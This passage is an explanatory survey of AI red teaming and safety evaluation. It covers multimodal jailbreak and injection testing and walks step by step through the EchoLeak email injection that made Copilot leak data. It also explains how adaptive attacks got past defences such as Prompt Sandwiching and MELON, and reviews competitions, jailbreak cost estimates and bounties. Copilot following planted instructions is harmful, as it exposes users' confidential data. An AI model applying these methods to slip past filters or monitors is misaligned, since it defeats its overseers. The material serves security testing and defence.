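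This comparison also assumes that the attacker can choose the route. A jailbreaker usually can, but someone planting a prompt injection may control only a photograph on a web page or a sign by the road. That attacker can't use typed text, even though it would work better. An application that accepts pictures from strangers gives attackers a route that a text-only application doesn't, so the premise is strongest for prompt injection.

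### A test plan for mixed inputs

A tester can put the same harmful request to the model in several forms, such as typed text, speech, text inside a picture, and a request split between picture and text. Testing 200 requests in five forms, with five tries each, produces 5,000 answers. Because each request is the same in every form, the tester can count the requests that succeed only through an image or only through sound. The average success rate for each form would not show this. The tester should report both the success rate for each form and the share of requests that succeeded in at least one form.

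Tests of each input form also need harmless requests as a control. If a model can't read a distorted request for a soup recipe, its failure to answer an equally distorted request for weapon instructions doesn't show that its safeguards worked, and the next version may be able to read both. Harmless requests also show whether a model avoids harmful answers by refusing every unclear picture.

The test plan should state which inputs the attacker controls in each test. In a jailbreak test, the attacker may control every input. In an injection test, the user's request should be ordinary and the attack should be only in the picture, recording or video. The tester should save the resized image, sampled frames and converted audio that reach the model, and apply any filters to those copies as well as to the original files.

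Developers have the weights, so they can run gradient attacks directly. They should also optimise images on any related open model and try them on the product, because Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between closely related models. Testers without the weights can still use adaptive attacks that need only the model's answers. The tests should cover every pair of choices among strategies, input types and languages. Language matters because, under one text attack in Ma and colleagues' report, Grok 4.1 Fast's safety rate was 97% in English and 3% in Chinese.

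The tester should fix the number of tries and the threshold for success in advance, and publish the full distribution of scores so that others can apply a different threshold. The automated judge needs the picture or recording along with the answer, because an answer such as "yes, mix them" looks harmless without the photograph. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each input type, and the tester should rerun the same test set after every model update.

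## Testing by attackers who adapt

Testers choose the attacks in a test plan for mixed inputs in advance, but a real attacker reads each refusal and changes the next attempt. To account for this, security testers have people play the attacker. They usually do this through penetration tests for ordinary software and red teaming for AI models.

### A penetration test and an AI red team on one product

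Suppose a company builds an email assistant on a large multimodal model and hires penetration testers and an AI red team to attack it before release.

| | Penetration test | AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named servers, addresses and accounts | A model or product, and a list of harms |
| Rules of engagement | Written permission, dates, forbidden techniques | Sometimes as strict, sometimes a single sentence |
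| What counts as a finding | Access or data the tester should not have | An answer or action that breaks a policy |
| Reproducibility | The same steps nearly always work again | The same prompt may work on one try in five |
| Use of the report | Fix each flaw and repeat the attack | Retrain, filter or restrict the model, then measure again |

The scope of an AI red team is often loosely defined. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 manual exercises and automated methods. Some instructions just asked the tester to make the model misbehave, while others named one risk and listed its subcategories.

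Penetration testers agree in writing on which systems they may touch. These rules of engagement matter more when a model can act, and an AI red team needs them if the assistant can send real email. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

An AI red team has to decide before testing what counts as a finding, whereas a penetration tester who has read the payroll database has clearly found something. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale AI does this. Graders rate the request before they see the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious. They also grade the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working attack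 tool count as providing the tool. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

The results are also harder to reproduce. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the attack success rate measured in one session may differ in the next.

Penetration testers still test the ordinary software around the model. For the model itself, *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration testing manager at the security firm NVISO, recommends stating limits on behaviour and testing them.

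Current written practice borrows heavily from penetration testing. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published in October 2026 by the application-security organisation OWASP, has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A penetration tester would recognise all of them, but some change meaning when applied to AI. Persistence, which on a server means keeping access after a restart, could mean planting an instruction in an assistant's memory that still works in a later conversation.

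### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails, files and chats. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak. The four-step attack let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything.

1. The email contained instructions for Copilot but seemed to address its human reader. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through.
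2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. The model followed the instructions and wrote some of that material into a web address in its answer.
3. Copilot's software normally removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The address belonged to an image, so the browser tried to load it automatically.
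4. The browser allowed images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker.

An AI red team would probably have found the first two steps, which depend on how a filter and a model process text. The last two are ordinary web flaws, an incomplete filter and an approved list that allows too much, and web penetration testers routinely look for both.

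But either team might have dismissed its half of the attack, and the theft was visible only when the two halves were combined. The red team would have seen the link filter remove the most obvious kind of link and concluded that no data could get out. The penetration tester might have rated the filter gap as minor, since only Copilot writes the answers and it would not be expected to attack its own user.

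A programmer can permanently close the gap in the link filter, but retraining the injection filter only makes the attack's first step less likely to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

### Whether AI red teaming is security testing

Two 2025 papers from Carnegie Mellon University argue that AI red teaming should draw on cyber red teaming. *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, by Sinha and colleagues, identifies habits from the older field that AI red teams often lack, such as stating which attacker they are imitating. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* calls AI red teaming a domain-specific evolution of cyber red teaming. It says AI red teams would gain formal rules of engagement and more realistic opponents, while cyber red teams would learn to handle flaws that nobody can patch. EchoLeak supports this position,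 since a team with only one of the two skill sets would have missed the attack.

Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) contains evidence for both sides. In one case study, the team attacked a video-processing AI product and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg that let an attacker make the server send requests of their choosing, which is security testing by any definition. In another, the team examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, which involves no attacker or break-in.

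Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) criticize this approach in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They trace red teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI, and argue that it inherited the assumption that harm is caused by a hostile person. But a model can do harm without an attacker, for example by judging speakers of a dialect more harshly. They also argue, partly from interviews with 22 practitioners, that testers' choice of prompts, categories and metrics helps determine what counts as harmful.

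The disagreement is partly about a word that now covers two jobs, testing against attackers and testing for harms that involve no attacker. The security framing fits the first job well, including prompt injection and most jailbreaks, and brings useful discipline. It fits the second badly, as with distressed users and biased judgements, because an attacker's skill and resources don't affect how often the harm occurs. A company that gives both jobs to its security department will probably neglect the second.

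### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

NVISO describes a team that shipped a chatbot with a rule never to reveal its instructions. The team had tested it against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation that wasn't in the test set.

Fixed sets of attacks give misleading results for two reasons. The attacks in them worked on some earlier model, so developers have had time to train against them. A fixed set also measures the average success rate, whereas an attacker looks for the attack that works best. Suppose a filter stops nine styles of attack completely and a tenth style gets through 90% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each style would show a 9% success rate. An attacker who tries every style a few times and keeps the one that works will then succeed 90% of the time.

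### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how far attack success rates can rise above the originally reported figures when attackers adapt to a defence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adjusting their methods to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

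| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ in every case tested, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| A secret the attacker shouldn't know | Data Sentinel in every case, MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

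For comparison, the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two injection defences in the first row, and MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2%.

The successful attacks show why the defences failed. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on that request. The attackers got around this by presenting their own task as something the model had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The attackers avoided the alarm by writing instructions that applied only in the first run, so the model didn't repeat the actions in the second.

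Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence they faced. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

These attackers arguably had advantages that real ones lack. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount of computing power. Their search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, which a product would normally hide. A real attacker also risks losing an account after too many suspicious requests.

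Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers have long assumed that attackers know the design, because a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the design leaks. They accept that some defences work by making an attack too expensive, but a few days on rented processors is not prohibitively expensive. Two of their results don't depend on the disputed advantages. The contestants had limited information and feedback, and the search beat MELON 76% of the time without using any information about how it worked.

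The reply refutes the claim that a defence is robust, but it doesn't show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues say that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. A company may reasonably want to know how much a filter slows down the rest, which requires measuring the cost and time needed to break it. Nasr and colleagues also warn that their success rates aren't comparable between defences, since each had its own benchmark. Their standard for future work is that researchers should try as hard as they can to break a defence and fail, though even that would show only that nobody has broken it yet.

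### Public competitions

A public competition can bring in many adaptive attackers at once. The company Gray Swan ran one for AI agents in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a successor competition held on the same platform.

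| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | Direct and indirect | Indirect prompt injection only |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 chats |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

In a 2025 competition with $171,800 in prizes, participants attacked AI agents that had simulated tools. They worked through 44 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. In one scenario, they tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun after it had been told that its user was 14 years old. Participants made every model commit every type of violation they were asked to cause.

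Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A tester who only chats with an agent will therefore miss the type of attack that succeeds more often.

The overall success rates depend on the denominator. In 2025, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the organisers report 12.7% because they count user sessions. In 2026, successes made up 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit. The similarity between the years means little, since the models, tasks and rules had all changed. The 2026 organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack that differed from another by one comma would still count as new. None of these figures estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because prizes attract skilled people and reward them for repeating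 whatever works.

Knowing which attacks transfer between models is probably more useful to testers than knowing the totals. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models in 2025 also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. A tester with little time should start with attacks that have worked on a highly resistant model. A second model used as a safeguard adds less protection if it comes from the same developer as the first.

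The organisers also turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Most of the 19 models they tested broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries, including two models that had not been in the competition. Like any fixed set of attacks, the benchmark will become outdated. The organisers plan to keep it private and add attacks from later competitions, which should slow this down.

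### Automated red teaming as an algorithm

Most automated red teaming uses three models and a loop.

1. An attacker model receives a goal, such as getting the target to reveal a password, and writes several prompts.
2. The target model answers each prompt.
3. A judge model scores the answers, for example from 1 to 10.
4. The program keeps the best prompts and gives them back to the attacker, with the answers and scores, as material for the next round.

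The loop stops when a score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. This resembles GPTFuzzer, except that the attacker can read a refusal and respond to it. A search improves only the prompts, while reinforcement learning also uses high scores to update the attacker's parameters, so the attacker gets better at attacking in general.

Studies disagree on whether programs are better attackers than people. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people were often faster on challenges that needed a creative idea. Only about 5% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest. Nasr and colleagues found that people did better, but they compared one automated search with the combined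 efforts of hundreds of people. A program may well beat a typical person but still miss attacks that the best of 500 people would find.

Reinforcement learning also tends to lose variety. A common objective for the attacker is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x) is the judge's score for prompt x, π is the attacker's distribution over prompts, π₀ is its distribution before training, and KL measures how far the two have moved apart. The best possible attacker then writes prompt x with a probability proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

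Suppose two attacks were equally likely at first and score 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the better attack becomes e¹ (about 2.7) times as likely as the weaker one, so the attacker still writes the weaker one 27% of the time. With β = 0.01, the better attack becomes e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, and the tester will hardly ever see the weaker one. A developer needs to know about both, since fixing the first may leave the model vulnerable to the second.

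*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) describes an early experiment in which the most strongly trained attacker drew offensive replies from a chatbot more than 40% of the time. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Later methods also reward prompts that differ from earlier ones. Whichever method they use, testers should report how many distinct attacks they found as well as the success rate.

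An attacker that optimises a score may learn to fool the judge instead of the target, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### How instructions shape what testers find

Feffer and colleagues tested whether the wording of an attacker's instructions changes the result. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers ran every attack on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

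Instructions that included examples led to successful attacks 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% without them. Instructions that defined the harm led to successful attacks less often (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate (14.9%) than short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%).

The level of detail in the instructions had a smaller effect overall, but it mattered on GLM-5.2, the largest target. Attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions specified physical harm in general, and about 5% when they specified loss of life or a particular poison. The higher rate doesn't make the general instruction a better test, because those attacks may have produced milder harms and a developer may care more about the poison.

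Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). These shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The effects are real but modest, and most of the variation came from neither source. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the rest because these features came with the five original templates, so other differences between the templates could explain the results.

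No people took part in the study, although all five templates had been written for people. It therefore shows that instructions steer an automated attacker, but not how much they steer a human one. Its advice that red teams publish their instructions holds either way, since a team may find few harms of some kind only because nobody told it to look for them.

### Single prompts and long conversations

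Most fixed tests send one prompt and grade one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) notes that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. According to Ryan's account, Anthropic warns that a model may handle the first message well but fail by the fifth. The paper also criticises refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well yet fail a user who needs help.

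Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used one model to press another over more than 100 turns. On the first turn, 85% to 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. This fell to 38% to 61% by turn 11 and 15% to 44% by turn 101. The study covers only three open-weight models and two harmful requests, and a classifier labeled the answers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

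Commercial models show a similar gap. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, found that attacks on a group of closed models succeeded 2% to 65% of the time with single prompts and 8% to 88% of the time with conversations. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer who relied on single prompts could have picked the wrong one.

Longer conversations fail more often partly because they give the model more chances to fail, as repeated tries of a single prompt do. If one inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation, a model with a constant, independent 2% risk per reply fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. Testers should therefore compare models on conversations of the same length and also report the failure rate for each turn. A rate that rises from turn to turn suggests that the attacker is weakening the safeguards as well as getting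 more tries.

Developers do test conversations, but often short ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes 60 single prompts and 40 conversations for each category of harm. People wrote the conversations, which average three turns. Only about half of the full set is adversarial. A three-turn test would end well before the eleventh turn, by which point Salmani and Lewis had seen most of the decline.

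## How often safeguards fail and what a break costs

In studies and competitions so far, attackers who could adapt and keep trying have broken nearly every model and defence. A pass-or-fail result doesn't help a company choose between two models or decide whether to add a new filter, because almost every large model fails. Testers can instead report the attack success rate, with its uncertainty, or how much effort an attacker needs to succeed for the first time.

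### Work factor in safes and ciphers

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they withstand people attacking them with tools. A TL-15 safe resists common hand and power tools for 15 minutes of working time, and a TL-30 safe for 30 minutes. A buyer can compare the rating with the time a burglar would have before a guard returns.

Cryptographers can calculate the effort needed to break a cipher if the best attack is to guess the key. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one needs about half that many tries on average. The DES cipher uses 56-bit keys, which have about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible values. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Searching all 128-bit keys would take the same machine about 5 × 10²¹ times as long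 as searching all DES keys.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to break a system's protection the work factor. They pointed out that many systems have no key to guess, so an attacker has to find a mistake in how the system was built, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A model's safeguards have the same problem, so testers have to attack the model and record how much effort it took.

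### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester tries n attacks, drawn independently from one source, and none of them works. If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can look for the value of p at which a run without successes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 attacks without a success, a tester can use the statistical rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

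If the success rate is 0.3%, an attacker who makes 1,000 fresh attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 58,400 attacks without a success, or about 58 for every attempt the attacker can make. The tester needs even more if the judge misses some successes. A judge that catches only three quarters of them raises the upper bound on the success rate from 3/n to 4/n, where n is the number of attacks tested.

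### Why testing can't establish very low rates

Butler and Finelli examined the difficulty of showing that ordinary software rarely fails in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For aircraft, the target may be less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one test rig, or 34 years on 10,000 rigs in parallel.

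They also considered whether using several independently written programs could reduce the testing needed. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and checking that the failures are independent would take as much testing as checking the low failure rate directly.

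Combining safeguards can give less protection than their separate failure rates imply. Suppose refusal training fails on 1% of attacks and an output filter misses 1% of harmful answers. Together they let through 0.01% of attacks if their failures are independent. But an attacker will look for a method that defeats both, such as putting the request and the answer in a code that neither safeguard recognizes.

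Language models are cheaper to test than aircraft. A million prompts at one cent each cost $10,000, and if none succeeds, the success rate for prompts from that source is probably below three in a million. Finding a representative source of prompts is harder than running enough of them, because attackers choose their inputs, whereas aircraft engineers can measure the conditions in which their software will run.

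### Extrapolating from a smaller test

Several methods are designed to predict failures over more attempts than a tester can run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in a test, but for a specific harmful text, the tester can still calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token.

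The researchers measure this probability p for each query, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the highest-scoring queries. They found that the share of queries above a given score falls off in a regular way:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

The tester fits a and b to the highest scores and extends the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries, ψ = (ln n + b) / |a|. Equivalently, −ln p for the worst query shrinks as a power of n.

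For example, if the worst of 1,000 test queries has a p of e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, and −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in queries, then the worst of 10,000 queries would have a p of e⁻⁸, or 0.03%. For 100,000 queries it would be 1.8%, and for a million, 14%. A test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly have shown no problem. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on up to a thousand times as many queries as they used for the fit, and most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem but too rough to set a precise limit.

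A second method predicts what happens when an attacker keeps varying one request. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues found that 10,000 variations broke GPT-4o on 89% of harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78%. The success rate after N tries roughly followed

−ln ASR(N) = a · N⁻ᵇ,

where ASR(N) is the share of requests on which at least one of N tries succeeds. If this share is 20% after 100 tries and b is 0.4, the formula predicts 53% after 1,000 tries and 77% after 10,000. When the researchers fitted the curve to 1,000 tries and predicted the result for 10,000, they were typically off by a few percentage points. The curve includes the judge's false flags, so it may overstate how many answers were really harmful.

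The growth is slower than it would be if every request had the same chance of succeeding. Imagine that half of the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.01%. The average is about 5%, which would suggest that 100 tries break 99% of requests. In fact they break nearly all of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 50% in total. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) builds this variation into the forecast. It assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Then

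ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. With 100 tries per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

All three methods extrapolate to more queries or tries of the kind the tester has already sampled, so they can't account for an attacker who switches to a different kind. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks with fixed templates succeeded on at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers got through.

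### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Testers can instead measure the effort needed to break a safeguard. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four commercial models using combinations of 67 known techniques. The techniques were 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 ways of transforming the content, including turning text into a picture, and 6 follow-up messages. These techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

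The team tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red teamer had put together from techniques that tend to work. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first ran each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. The attack then had to succeed on half of another 24 before the team ran it on all 72. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

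| Model | Random attacks found universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided attacks found universal (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models with no universal jailbreaks, and found none on them either. A newer version isn't always safer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

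For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rate depended heavily on who chose the attacks. Only 1.8% of the random attacks were universal (95% interval about 1.1% to 2.8%), compared with 46% of the expert's attacks, although both sets used the same 67 techniques and the expert did not tune the attacks to a particular model. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty about random combinations, but it would badly mislead anyone who expected a skilled attacker.

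The automated judge probably undercounted successful jailbreaks. Its three checks had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and specific enough to be harmful. On 600 human-labelled answers, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, including 33% of those in biology. With a 33% miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would have a measured success rate of 67%, below the 75% threshold. Attacks can still pass, as ten biological jailbreaks did on Grok 4.3, but the judge's misses make the lack of any on Grok 4.5 weaker evidence that none exist.

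The zeros for Claude and GPT are less likely to be due to missed successful jailbreaks. People read 100 answers each from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review they counted none as successful.

### How FAR.AI calculates the dollar figures

FAR.AI's headline cost per universal jailbreak is about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that they spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

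They also estimate the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and keeps it if at least four succeed. A candidate that survives gets up to 103 tries in all, enough to have an 80% chance of confirming a jailbreak that really works 85% of the time while accepting one at the 75% threshold only 5% of the time. The estimated cost is

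cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · D.

Here c is the average price of a query, s is the share of candidates that remain after the first eight tries, V is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both stages, and D is a correction for near-duplicates. With invented values of c = $0.02, s = 0.1, V = 1,000, W = 20 and D = 2, the cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35. An attacker who skipped the first stage and gave every candidate 103 tries would pay $206.

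| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

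The cost for a single domain depends heavily on the method used. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with a cost of $24. In the table, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which the random search succeeded. The order of the models stayed the same in all of Timm and colleagues' checks, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any one price.

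The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of the difference. It measures the overlap between two jailbreaks as the fraction of their combined techniques that they share. If each uses four techniques and three are the same, they share three of five, an overlap of 0.6. Ten equally good jailbreaks that all overlap this much count as only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 distinct ones, so the estimated cost rises by a factor of 6.4.

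This correction is debatable. If 10 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random needs about 100 tries to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one change.

The announcement also overstates the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as working in every domain. The paper counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and the random search found none in biology.

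All the dollar figures cover only the price of queries, not the work of building the toolkit or the risk that a developer notices thousands of requests about weapons and closes the account. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the figures indicate relative difficulty rather than an actual price. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so an attacker might pay for a jailbreak and get instructions that don't work.

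### What an empty search shows

When a search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace W with 3.0, the value of −ln(0.05). This is the rule of three again. Zero successes among 1,000 candidates are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.3%, so an attacker would need at least 333 candidates on average.

They interpret the result as 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the formula estimates the average cost, so some attackers would spend less. If exactly 0.3% of candidates were universal jailbreaks, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one within the first 333 candidates, which is the average number needed.

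The $14,200 figure also works as a common cap, so readers can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. It appears in all 12 cells without a success, including Grok's and Gemini's cells for biology, even though the price of a query differs between models. It stays the same for an attacker who skips the first stage, although that attacker sends many more queries.

A rate below 0.3% could still mean many jailbreaks, because the techniques have more than 100 million combinations and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The 500 expert attacks make such a high number less plausible, but the rule of three doesn't apply to them directly because the red teamer didn't choose them at random.

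The search gives no bound outside these combinations. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the target's answers. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them on every request would have cost too much. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol was one of the two models on which FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI had searched only one set of attacks.

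### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably produces usable help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's.

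A failure is much more informative than a pass because it gives the developer a working jailbreak to rerun and shows that the model lacks protection its competitors have. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, and to add major new models to the leaderboard. The July results shouldn't be applied to later versions, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models.

### Expert hours and bounties

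The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers must work to break a model's safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies puts the times at about 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. This is real progress, but a pass-or-fail result would hide it because the testers broke both models.

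The time needed to break safeguards also depends on the kind of harm. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harms, which suggests that developers have concentrated their defences on a few domains. He also found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more secure.

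Anthropic has used bounties to get people to spend thousands of hours attacking its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody succeeded. But this version refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. In that test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to pass eight levels. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

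The results don't show that the first system was stronger, even though it seems to have held and the second seems to have failed. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours is compatible with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. Finding one in 3,700 hours is compatible with a rate anywhere from one per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours. These ranges overlap widely, and the two contests used different questions.

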